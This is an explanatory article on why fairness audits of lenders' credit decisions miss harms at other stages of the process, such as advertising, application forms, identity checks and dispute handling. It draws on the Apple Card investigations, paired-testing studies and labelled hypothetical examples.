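# Why audits of a single decision miss harms earlier and later in a process

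## What a point-of-decision audit measures

An algorithmic fairness audit tests whether an automated system treats groups of people alike, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants. Lenders, employers, advertising platforms and child-protection agencies all use software to sort people, and auditors usually examine only the moment when that software approves a loan, shortlists a candidate or flags a family for investigation. People can also be harmed earlier, if they never see an advert or cannot complete an application form, and later, if a firm mishandles their dispute or chases them for money they do not owe.

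Consumer lending is a good example of how point-of-decision audits work, because US lenders have used scoring formulas for decades and have been subject to a federal ban on credit discrimination for about fifty years. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes the lenders' compliance programmes as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work in practice.

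### The stages of a consumer loan

Someone who takes out a credit card or personal loan passes through a series of stages that firms call the customer lifecycle. The first is marketing, in which the lender's marketing department chooses an audience and an advertising platform or mailing house delivers the offer to some of that audience. US card issuers also prescreen people by taking a list from a credit bureau, removing those they do not want, and ranking the rest by how likely each person is to respond, repay and bring in a profit. Anyone who accepts the offer moves on to onboarding, which covers the application form and the identity and fraud checks. A product or operations team usually owns the form, while an outside vendor often supplies the identity check.

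The next stage is the decision, which lenders call underwriting. The credit-risk department uses a model to score each applicant and a set of rules to turn the score into a yes or a no, though at some lenders staff review borderline cases by hand. The same department, or one close to it, handles pricing, which covers the interest rate, the fees and, on a card, the credit limit. Servicing begins once the account is open and includes everything the firm does with the account from then on, such as billing, disputes, refunds and help for customers in hardship. Operations staff and call centres, some of them contractors, do this work. A borrower who misses payments moves to collections, which the lender may run itself or pass to an outside agency.

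Unequal treatment can enter at any of these stages. *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, lists places for a card issuer to look: the languages and images in its adverts, the exceptions its underwriters make, the quality of its foreign-language call centres, and the way its collectors offer payment plans or waive fees. The industry has therefore known for more than a decade that stages other than the decision might be worth checking.

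### The measures

A point-of-decision audit tests one decision step, using only the people who reached it and the outcome recorded there. Auditors usually start with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the reference group's. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit, so the ratio is 67/90, or 0.74.

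The common warning line of 0.80 comes from employment law, where four US agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They can still act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant. They also look first at an employer's whole selection process, and examine its individual components mainly when the total shows a gap. Software developers tend to drop these qualifications when they borrow the line as a general test of legal compliance, a habit that Raghavan and Kim describe.

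The line is also losing its official backing. Justice Department lawyers concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines conflict with employment-discrimination law, and federal hiring rules dropped them on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House its own proposal to withdraw them, according to the legal news service Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. For lenders, the number was always just a convention. Skanderson and Ritter noted in 2014 that no financial regulator had said how large a gap had to be to become a compliance problem, and lenders told Black and colleagues much the same a decade later.

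A raw ratio cannot separate unequal treatment from unequal finances, so auditors add a regression with controls. They take a sample of approved and rejected applications and fit a formula for the chance of rejection:

log-odds of rejection = a + b × (membership of group B) + c₁ × (credit score) + c₂ × (debt-to-income ratio) + …

The controls are the factors that the lender's written policy tells underwriters to weigh. The number b measures how much the odds of rejection differ by group among applicants who look the same on every control. If b is positive and too large to be chance, Skanderson and Ritter claim only that the data are consistent with underwriters treating the groups differently. The formula may leave out something that underwriters legitimately considered, or it may miss a trade-off, such as an old bankruptcy offset by years of clean repayment. Auditors therefore do a comparative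 file review. They pull the files of rejected minority applicants to whom the formula assigned a low chance of rejection, match them with approved white applicants who look similar, and read both sets to find out why the decisions differed.

This method suits decisions in which a person used judgment. When software makes the whole decision, every applicant faces the same rules, so auditors instead ask whether the rules themselves weigh more heavily on one group. Lawyers call this disparate impact. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on how different legal doctrines would judge the same lending algorithm, sets out the usual three-step test. A plaintiff shows that a neutral-looking practice produces unequal outcomes, the lender gives a business justification, and the plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same business interest. In July 2026 the Consumer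 Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, withdrew the doctrine from its rules with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). However, Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the statute itself to include the doctrine.

With a scoring model, the alternative is another model that predicts repayment about as well and leaves a smaller gap between groups. Swapping one input can be enough to produce one. Income, for example, correlates with race and is a limited measure of whether a person can carry a debt. Skanderson and Ritter suggested replacing it with the ratio of debts to income, which carries less risk of a disparate impact and may predict default better.

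### One lender, two groups

A hypothetical lender shows how much of the process these measures cover. Groups A and B each contain 10,000 people, all equally eligible for the same card. The lender's adverts reach 4,000 people in group A and 3,000 in group B. The table follows both groups from the adverts to the end of the process.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
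| Eligible people | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| See an advert | 4,000 (40%) | 3,000 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Complete an application | 2,000 (50%) | 1,200 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Win approval | 1,200 (60%) | 660 (55%) | 0.92 |
| Avoid wrongful fees | 1,080 (90%) | 528 (80%) | 0.89 |
| Whole process | 10.8% | 5.3% | 0.49 |

An auditor with the lender's decision file divides group B's 55% approval rate by group A's 60% and gets 0.92, well above the 0.80 threshold. Following the same people from the first advert to the last bill gives 1,080 good outcomes in group A and 528 in group B, a ratio of 0.49, because the shortfalls at each stage multiply. Both calculations are correct, but the decision file covers only 3,200 of the 20,000 people. The file also records as successes 252 borrowers who later paid fees they did not owe, more than half of them from group B, the smaller group of borrowers.

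A conscientious auditor would investigate further even with an approval ratio of 0.92. With this many applicants, a five-point gap in approval rates is about 2.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, so the auditor would run the regression and ask the lender to look for a less discriminatory model. If the search succeeds completely and the new model approves 60% of both groups, Group B will have 720 borrowers, of whom 576 avoid wrongful fees. The ratio for the whole process would then rise from 0.49 to 0.53.

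The figures are made up, and real ones would be harder to get. The example depends heavily on the assumption that both groups are equally eligible, which a lender would have trouble checking because it knows little about the finances of people who never apply.

### Why auditors settle on the decision

Approval is the easiest stage to measure because it ends in a yes or a no, which an auditor can count without having to decide what a good outcome would have been. The quality of a call-centre conversation or the patience of a debt collector is harder to measure. The approval decision also belongs to a single department, credit risk, which can explain the model and change it.

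A lender already has most of the data for this audit, because it keeps each applicant's details, score and result to run its business. It usually lacks the applicant's race, which US lenders routinely collect only for mortgages, but it can estimate race from surname and address. The CFPB published a method for this, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and Black and colleagues found lenders using it as a standard.

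Auditing is harder at the marketing stage. To test a prescreened mailing, an auditor has to compare the people who got the offer with a baseline population of people who might have got it, and has to decide who belongs in that baseline. Skanderson and Ritter discuss whom to exclude. Children, the dead, people outside the lender's market and people who have opted out of offers plainly don't belong. People who have recently missed payments arguably don't either, unless the lender's staff sometimes make exceptions for them. Each choice changes the result, and a lender who dislikes the result can dispute the baseline. This dispute rarely arises at the decision stage, where the applicants are the baseline.

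The law also encourages a focus on single decisions, despite its wording. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "against any applicant, with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction". "Any aspect" includes servicing and collections, but it is unclear whether "applicant" covers people who have not applied, and Skanderson and Ritter found official texts supporting both readings for prescreened offers. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact must also trace the gap to an identifiable policy or practice, which is easier when the gap comes from a scoring model than when it builds up through an advert, a form and a billing system under three different managers.

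### What lenders test in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations about how lenders run these tests. Everyone who worked at a lender subject to the credit-discrimination laws described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Many said the unit starts by giving each model a risk rating, which determines how deeply the model is tested. One vendor explained that models closer to the consumer carry more risk. The highest-risk models, such as those for underwriting and pricing, get the full disparate-impact review, and the rest get a lighter one.

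Triaging models is a sensible way for the unit to ration effort, but it also limits what a lender can find. A dispute queue that staff clear by hand, or an application page that fails on older phones, contains no model to triage, so some other part of the firm would have to check it.

Full reviews varied considerably. Interviewees named the adverse impact ratio, the standardised mean difference (the gap between two groups' average scores, in units of the scores' spread) and marginal effects, which express the gap as a change in the probability of approval. One lender treated a model as low risk if the predicted gap in default rates between Black and white borrowers was no wider than the past gap. Another often skipped statistical testing for ordinary credit models because it considered their inputs standard and thought it would not know what to change. An engineer said that testing mostly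 covered race and sex, although the law protects several other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

Firms varied just as widely in how they searched for a less discriminatory model. Most interviewees relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one input, retrains the model, checks whether the gap has narrowed and then tries the next input. A few described building thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest of those that performed within one or two per cent of the best. Other firms would accept no loss of performance, which rules out most alternatives before the search begins. The business side usually made the final decision, and could reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk.

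Many lenders also kept their model-builders away from data on race and sex because they feared that using it would count as discrimination. At some lenders, the builders could not see the fairness results either. One engineer said colleagues were told only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it.

Interviewees said lenders did this work because regulators examine them routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and staff worried more about those examinations than about lawsuits. The evidence is limited because the researchers spoke to nobody at smaller lenders, people describing their own compliance work have reason to flatter it, and the interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rules. The interviews cover large lenders under steady supervision, so they give a fairly favorable picture of the point-of-decision audit.

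### What the decision audit does well

Even so, supervised lenders had to do some minimum testing that firms in other fields often do not do. Black and colleagues spoke to a vendor who knew the insurance business and said they did not see regular bias testing there.

A point-of-decision audit is good at catching faults inside the decision, such as an input that stands in for race, an underwriter who forgives a low credit score for only some applicants, or a model that the lender has applied to the wrong people. Skanderson and Ritter cite a 2012 case in which federal regulators alleged that American Express Centurion Bank had used a new scoring model for applicants aged 35 and under for eight months while keeping older applicants on the previous system. An auditor can find a fault like that by comparing approvals by age and checking which model produced each score. The lender can usually fix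 it too, because one department owns the model and can test a replacement on past applications before using it on new ones.

Auditors can also look beyond approval rates. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits an online lender using a test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets a higher bar for one group, it approves only that group's safest applicants, so its loans to them should earn more than its other loans. The researchers found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, the opposite of what a higher bar would produce, and that loans to men earned less than loans to women. They traced the differences to risk models that misjudged some groups. Adding race and gender to the models would correct the error, but the law forbids lenders to do that. Comparing approval rates could not have shown any of this. But the test needs repayment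 records, so it covers only people who applied, were approved and took the loan.

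## Apple Card: cleared on credit decisions, penalised for marketing and servicing

Two regulators investigated the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in the United States in August 2019. New York's financial regulator examined the credit decisions and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination. The CFPB examined marketing and servicing, and penalised both companies in 2024.

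### The complaints and the New York inquiry

Goldman set the credit policy, decided who got a card and on what terms, and investigated customers' disputes. Apple designed the adverts and the iPhone screens where customers managed their accounts.

On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what spouses acquire as belonging to both. He added that a customer service agent could not explain the difference, and that Goldman made new customers wait six months for a higher limit. Many people replied, including a co-founder of Apple who had also received far better terms than his wife. Within days Goldman reviewed both couples' files, raised the two women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month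 wait.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Investigators read several thousand pages of company records and interviewed applicants who had complained of discrimination. They also obtained Goldman's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the roughly eleven weeks between the launch and the first complaints. The department's statistical unit, which runs fair-lending examinations of all New York's state-chartered banks, analysed the data with regressions.

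Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The investigators found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman had judged women and men by different standards. They also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. In every case the bank identified lawful factors such as credit score, income, existing debt or missed payments.

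Many of the couples wrongly believed that spouses who share their finances are legally entitled to the same credit terms. Their credit records usually differed. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one. A product rule made these differences matter more. Couples often share a credit card by making one spouse an authorised user, which involves no credit check, but the Apple Card did not allow authorised users, so both spouses had to apply and be underwritten separately. The companies had made that rule before anyone applied, and a test of the scoring model would not examine it.

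The New York finding is strong evidence on the question the investigators asked. They had the full file of applicants and did their own analysis instead of relying on the bank's. But they published no approval rates, average limits or regression results, so outsiders cannot see how large the raw gap between women and men was, or which factors the regression held constant. The finding would still be correct if women had received lower limits on average because their recorded credit characteristics were weaker. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward even when a lender complies with the law.

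The investigators did look beyond the model. They criticised Goldman for not explaining credit terms to customers, although federal law requires an explanation only when a lender refuses credit. They also thought Goldman had rushed the launch to meet internal deadlines and had not prepared for applicants who would be surprised by its decisions. Their criticism of customer service concerned credit terms and appeals against those terms, and they wrote nothing about how Goldman handled disputed charges.

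### The federal orders of October 2024

On 23 October 2024 the CFPB issued one order against each company. Both companies consented without admitting or denying the findings.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman describes the rush in more detail. Under the companies' 2017 agreement, Apple could seek $25 million in damages for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused. Internal presentations before the launch warned of tight timelines and noted that Goldman had never before outsourced a customer contact centre on a large scale. On 16 August 2019, four days before the launch, Goldman's board received a presentation on an outside assessment of the card's readiness. The board was told that there were "no significant impediments to launch", but also that the disputes system was "not fully ready" because of technological problems.

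A cardholder who finds a wrong charge on a statement can send the lender a billing error notice. Federal rules give the lender 30 days to acknowledge the notice, and two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to investigate and send a letter with the result. Until then the lender may not report the disputed amount to a credit bureau as unpaid.

Goldman broke these rules from August 2019 until at least December 2021. It sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and about 145,000 resolution letters late or not at all, and it missed both deadlines in about 124,000 cases. Customers could not tell whether they had to pay the disputed sum on their next bill to avoid interest. Goldman also failed to correct thousands of real billing errors on time, and it held customers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorised use without investigating properly. It made hundreds of improper reports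 to credit bureaus about sums still in dispute, and the CFPB found that these affected the customers' creditworthiness.

Apple caused a separate failure in the same process, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against it. Customers could dispute a charge by tapping "Report an Issue" in the phone's Wallet app, which sent the complaint to Apple to forward to Goldman. In June 2020 Apple added another form, with a message that Goldman or Apple would "need a little more information". Nobody told customers that they had to complete this form to get an answer, and tens of thousands did not complete it. Apple never forwarded their disputes, and neither company investigated them. This went on until at least July 2021.

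The marketing findings concern interest-free instalments for Apple devices, which the companies introduced in December 2019. Buyers had to choose the plan at checkout, but Apple's adverts stressed how easy it was, and a cardholder could reasonably think that buying an iPhone with the card was enough to join. Until at least July 2020, Apple's website did not show the option to shoppers using a browser other than Safari, or using Safari in private mode. Thousands of buyers complained that they had paid interest on purchases they believed were interest-free. Until at least August 2020, anyone who had missed the option had to return the device and buy it again to get the plan. Goldman shared responsibility because its contract required it to check the adverts and the checkout process for legal compliance.

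Goldman also misled customers about refunds. The card agreement led them to expect that a refund on an ordinary purchase would stay with their ordinary balance. More than ten thousand times, when a refund was larger than that balance, Goldman put it towards the customer's instalment debt instead.

### Penalties, and what remains of the orders

The CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and set aside at least $19.8 million for redress, and ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty. It also told Goldman to submit a compliance plan at least 90 days before offering any new credit card that it would issue and service itself. In Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe*, a spokesperson said the bank had already dealt with certain "technological and operational challenges" and with the customers they affected.

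The CFPB, by then under different leadership, ended Apple's consent order after eleven months with its *Order Terminating the Consent Order*, filed on 22 September 2025. The agency noted that Apple had paid the penalty, and it waived any alleged failure to comply. It gave no reason for ending the order early and did not withdraw its findings. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* described the decision as one of a series of early terminations, made as the agency tried to clear existing cases before expected staff cuts.

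The order against Goldman still appears to be in force. In July 2026 the docket on the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* page listed only the order and the bank's consent to it, both from October 2024. The order runs until at least October 2029 unless the CFPB ends it early.

Goldman Sachs (2026) announced in January that it had agreed to transfer the Apple Card programme to Chase, part of JPMorgan Chase. Chase was still preparing to take over in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* (2026). Under the CFPB order, Goldman must get the new owner to agree in writing to comply with all the provisions that apply to it. One of the provisions that bind only Goldman requires the bank to credit the full disputed amount whenever it fails to acknowledge a billing error notice on time. Customers will therefore lose that protection when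 their accounts move, although the ordinary federal deadlines will still apply.

### What the 2021 data could have shown

The table lists both regulators' findings alongside the stages where the problems arose. The last column covers only the underwriting data that New York's investigators analysed.

| Finding | Stage | Period | Visible in the underwriting data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar outcomes for women and men with equivalent credit | Decision and pricing | August to November 2019 | Yes |
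| Poor explanations and a six-month wait to appeal | Servicing | From August 2019; Goldman dropped the wait in November | No; investigators learned of them from complaints and interviews |
| Goldman's failures on disputes | Servicing | August 2019 to at least December 2021 | No; application records do not cover later disputes |
| Misleading instalment adverts and checkout | Marketing | December 2019 to at least July 2020 | No; the plan began after the data ended |
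| Refunds that Goldman put towards instalment debt | Servicing | December 2019 to at least May 2021 | No; same reason |
| Disputes that Apple did not forward | Servicing | June 2020 to at least July 2021 | No; Apple added the form after the data ended |

The investigators' data could not show the later harms, for two reasons. The instalment plan and Apple's extra form did not exist when the data ended in November 2019, so even a complete record of every customer up to then would not have included them. The trouble with disputes had already begun, but to find it the investigators would have needed the dispute log, with the date of each notice and reply, rather than more applicants or a better regression.

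The New York investigators might have found the marketing and servicing problems another way. Their report came out in March 2021, while Apple and Goldman were still mishandling disputes and after the period for which the CFPB found the instalment adverts misleading. Goldman received tens of thousands of complaints about instalment enrolment, presumably many of them while the New York inquiry was open. The investigators also knew that Goldman had hurried the launch, and could have asked which other systems had not been ready. They did not list the records they read, so outsiders cannot tell whether they saw the warning to Goldman's board. They interviewed applicants who suspected discrimination, a group that would not necessarily include customers waiting for an answer about a wrong charge.

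The two regulators asked different questions, so the CFPB's action does not mean the New York inquiry failed. New York investigated whether Goldman treated women worse than men when it granted credit, which requires comparing groups. The CFPB applied rules on billing errors and on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which protect every customer and require no such comparison. It did not allege that women waited longer for answers than men, and it published no breakdown by sex. The public record therefore does not show whether the failures on disputes were also a fairness problem in the sense that a point-of-decision audit measures.

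A fairness audit of the dispute process could have passed it even if Goldman answered many disputes late. If the bank had answered 40% of men's disputes and 40% of women's disputes late, 60% of each group's disputes would have been answered on time, giving an adverse impact ratio of 1.00. An audit of servicing therefore has to report how often the process fails, as well as whether the failure rate differs between groups.

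The case is also not an example of displacement, in which a change at one stage raises harm at another. The New York inquiry missed Goldman's trouble with disputes but cannot have started it, because the trouble began at the launch, almost three months before the first complaints about credit limits. In response to the complaints and the inquiry, Goldman relaxed its rules on appeals, and in June 2020 the two companies launched a programme to help rejected applicants qualify. Apple added its extra dispute form in the same month, but neither regulator connected the form to the programme, and nothing in their findings suggests that work on credit decisions took staff or money away from disputes.

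## People who never reach the decision

An approval rate is the number of people a lender approves divided by the number who apply. It leaves out anyone who saw no offer, got no reply to an enquiry, accepted a different product or gave up halfway through the form. These people are missing from both numbers, so the rate need not fall when a lender loses them. New York's data on the Apple Card had this denominator problem because it covered only people who had applied for the card.

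### How a harsher start can improve the approval rate

Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B want the same credit card. In each group, 600 have strong finances and an 80% chance of approval, and 400 have weak finances and a 30% chance. If everyone applies, the lender approves 600 people in each group, or 60%.

Now suppose the lender asks for extra documents that people in group B are less likely to have ready. Sixty of the strong candidates in group B give up, and so do 300 of the weak ones, who doubt that applying is worth the effort. The other 640 apply, and the lender approves 462 of them, or 72%. An auditor who divides 72% by group A's 60% gets an adverse impact ratio of 1.20 and concludes that group B does better. Yet group B holds 462 cards to group A's 600, a ratio of 0.77. Adding controls to the audit would not reveal this gap, because the lender judges every applicant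 it sees by the same rules.

The approval rate could also fall if the extra documents mostly put off strong candidates, who can easily go to another lender. If people drop out for reasons unrelated to their finances, such as having an old phone, the rate stays at 60% however many leave. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the approval rate how many people dropped out earlier, or whether anyone did.

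The same limit applies to careful research on lending decisions. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential mortgage application data and found that observable risk factors explain most of the gap in denials between minority and white applicants. This is fairly reassuring about the decision, but only for people who had an application on file.

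### Enquiries that get no answer

US mortgage borrowers usually deal first with a loan originator, a licensed salesperson who answers questions, suggests products and helps with the application but does not approve the loan. In *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) tested whether originators respond equally to Black and white enquirers. In spring 2012 they sent two emails, a week apart, to each of 5,181 originators. The emails asked for similar information in different words, and many mentioned a credit score. The researchers used sender names such as Brendan Nelson and Jamal Washington to signal race.

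The researchers counted replies written by a person within two weeks. White names got one 68.3% of the time and Black names 65.7%, a gap of 2.6 points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Originators were also more likely to send white names a follow-up message (6.9% against 5.2%).

A stricter comparison uses only the originators who received emails from one white name and one Black name. Half of them answered both, 16% answered neither, 17.9% answered only the white name, and 16.1% answered only the Black name. Since the one-sided replies go in both directions, some presumably occurred because the originator missed the other email. Hanson and colleagues therefore took the difference, 1.8% of originators, as the net rate of discrimination. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

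The paper's best-known figure is that a Black name had the same effect as a credit score 71 points lower. Emails with high scores, averaging 725, got replies 3.7 percentage points more often than emails with low scores, averaging 625. The race gap of 2.6 percentage points is 71% of that, which corresponds to 71 points of the 100-point difference in scores. The figure assumes that replies increase steadily with credit scores, and it makes a small gap sound large. Emails with Black names got replies 96% as often as emails with white names, and a borrower whom one originator ignores can write to another. When both senders reported the same level of credit, the gap was 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance, although that comparison used fewer emails.

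Still, nobody in the experiment applied for a loan, so no lender's application file could have shown any of this. The method, called paired testing, avoids the denominator problem because the researchers decide who enquires and know exactly how the two people in each pair differ. But it measures only the first contact and cannot show how many real customers gave up as a result.

In-person paired tests have found larger gaps. For the CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets*, the agency and the Justice Department sent pairs of trained testers, one Black and one white, to 50 bank branches in Virginia and New York in 2023. The testers posed as small business owners looking for credit. Lenders expressed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers and 23% of the Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential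 Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024). Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the Black testers had slightly stronger finances on paper, so credit quality cannot explain the gap. But the test covered only 100 visits in two counties, and the CFPB warned against generalising the results to the wider market.

Bank staff also steered Black testers more often towards other products, such as business credit cards or loans secured on property. Steering is especially hard to find in a lender's records. A business owner who asks about an ordinary loan and leaves with a credit card appears as an approval in the card file and is absent from the loan file, so an audit of either product would miss the steering.

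### Applications that stay incomplete

A person who starts a mortgage application leaves a record, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires nearly all US mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive and what happened to them. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) uses these reports to follow more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. With controls for the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood, Black applicants were 41% more likely than white applicants to leave an application incomplete and 13% more likely to withdraw it. They were also 78% more likely to be refused and 25% more likely to turn down an approved loan.

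The gap in refusals is the largest of the four, so auditors are right to examine the decision. But an auditor who counts only approvals and refusals leaves out everyone who withdrew or did not finish. Meehan and Park also found that Black borrowers were less likely to leave an application incomplete when the loan was insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which suggests that the type of loan and its paperwork matter, as well as the applicant.

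Some evidence seems to point the other way. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities* reports that lenders gave "incomplete credit application" as the reason for 21.5% of refusals of white applicants and 24.1% of refusals of Asian applicants. With controls, refused minority applicants were no more likely than similar white ones to be given this reason, according to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage denials for minorities have different reasons than whites*. The two findings can both be true because they cover different files. When documents are missing, the lender may refuse the application, close it as incomplete, or record it as withdrawn if the applicant gives up. The Minneapolis figures include only the refusals.

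Applicants may also fail to finish because they get too little help. Frame, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, matched applications to the loan officers who handled them. In their earlier working paper, which covers about 5.65 million applications to buy a home in 2018 and 2019, applicants completed 83.7% of the applications they opened. When the officer was white, minority applicants were about 2 percentage points less likely to finish than similar white applicants. With a minority officer, the gap was 1.1 to 1.5 points smaller.

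Applicants who were more likely to finish might have sought out minority officers. To check this, the researchers relied on officers tending to work the same days each week, so that who is on duty when someone applies is partly luck. The results were very similar. Minority officers also did not seem to be helping weak borrowers through. In a separate set of FHA loans, minority borrowers with white officers defaulted 1.7 percentage points more often than comparable white borrowers, and this gap disappeared with minority officers. Frame and colleagues think minority officers often understand minority applicants' circumstances better and know when it is worth documenting an unusual source of income.

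A minority applicant with a white officer was 5 percentage points less likely to end up with a loan, and by rough arithmetic unfinished applications account for about 2 of those points. The comparison is weaker for unfinished files than for refusals, because an unfinished file often has no credit score. The researchers could control for income, age and loan size, but could not tell how many of the applicants who didn't finish would have qualified.

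A lender can examine its own form by counting how many people from each group start and finish each screen. If group B leaves mainly at the screen that asks for payslips, the lender can show a simpler screen to a random half of visitors and see whether more of them finish. But a lender that estimates race from surname and address cannot assign a group to anyone who leaves before typing them.

### Identity checks that reject real people

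Many lenders also require an online identity check, in which the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software then checks that the document is valid, the faces match and the selfie shows a live person. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), the US General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, recruited 3,991 people to try five commercial systems on their own phones. The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of genuine people whom the software rejects.

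The best system rejected 10.5% of genuine people. Three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. The researchers calculated how far a group's rate could differ from the system's average by chance, and flagged any group outside that range. One system rejected 15.8% on average, and its rates for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin tones were above the upper limit of 21.3%. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than chance would explain.

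The unflagged systems may still have been unfair. One had an allowed range of 6.4% to 22.2%, so it could have rejected one group at about one and a half times its average rate without being flagged. Three others came close to their upper limits for people with the darkest skin. The system that rejected more than half of all genuine users had no flagged groups.

The study also leaves out people who dropped out before completing all five checks. The researchers warned that these people may have been less comfortable with the technology, so the true error rates could be higher. But a lender that lets people try again or visit a branch will lose fewer customers than these rates suggest.

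A lender cannot easily measure this error from its own logs, because the people who fail a check include real fraudsters. If the lender treats every failure as suspected fraud and removes it before counting applications, the approval rate also leaves out the genuine people it rejected. The study therefore recruited volunteers and had staff review each transaction by hand. Williamson (2024), in *Comments of National Consumer Law Center*, argued on behalf of low-income clients that opaque identity requirements shut vulnerable people out of banking. A test like this one could check that claim at an individual bank.

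### Why people dispute the benchmark

Paired tests, screen counts and volunteers all start with someone who makes contact. To find people who never do, an auditor needs a benchmark population, like the baseline for a prescreened mailing. In cases about redlining, where a lender avoids neighbourhoods because of who lives there, US authorities compare the locations of a lender's mortgage applications with the rest of its market. A lender's Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) reports and a map may be enough to bring such a case, according to *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026), a mortgage lawyer's opinion article in National Mortgage Professional.

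Lenders can reply that one group was simply less interested. The application data cannot settle the argument, as this made-up example shows.

| | Group A | Group B if fewer people hear of the loan | Group B if fewer people want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hear of the loan | 4,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Apply | 2,000 (50%) | 1,200 (50%) | 1,200 (30%) |

The lender receives 1,200 applications from group B either way. Only the middle row separates the two explanations, and the data for that row often belong to an advertising platform, whose software may have skewed who saw the advert. Comparing the lender with its competitors helps. If they receive many applications from the same streets, a lack of interest there is unlikely to be the explanation. But if every lender neglects those streets, the benchmark will be too low and they will all look normal.

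People may also be put off by how a lender treated them before. The Philadelphia Fed's *Do Mortgage Borrowing Experiences Differ by Race and Ethnicity* (2025) uses a national survey of recent mortgage borrowers. Among those buying a home with a conventional loan (one without government insurance), Black borrowers were about 20 percentage points more likely than comparable white borrowers to report a delayed closing. The paper also examines who paid off their loans in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates had dropped sharply and many people were refinancing. Each extra percentage point on a homeowner's old rate raised the chance of paying off the loan by 11 percentage points if the original purchase had gone smoothly, and by only about half as much if it had been delayed.

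The difference is barely statistically significant, and paying off a loan is an imperfect sign of refinancing. If the difference is real, some people who look uninterested in a refinancing offer were discouraged by lenders years earlier.

### Software that decides who reaches a person

Lenders now use AI at the enquiry stage too. According to the article in National Mortgage Professional, widely used sales software ranks potential customers by how likely they are to take out a loan, and voice assistants decide which callers speak to a loan officer and which go to a chatbot. The ranking software usually learns from the lender's past sales. If staff answered some groups less often, fewer of those people became customers, and the software may rank similar people lower. They would then get fewer calls, and the next round of training data would include even fewer sales to them.

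A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in who gets called when staff call only the people at the top of the list. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and group B's average is one-fifth of a standard deviation below group A's. If staff call everyone whose score would be in the top 30% of group A, they call about 23% of group B, a ratio of 0.78. If they have time only for scores in the top 10% of group A, they call about 7% of group B, a ratio of 0.69.

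The article gives a lawyer's reasoning but no measurements, and the published evidence on AI in lending mostly concerns other tasks. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2025) gave real loan applications to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and changed only the signals of the applicant's race. Several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and the gap was wider for riskier loans. Simple changes to the instructions reduced it. The study tested only the lending decision, but a model that has learned the same racial associations could plausibly apply them when it sorts enquiries.

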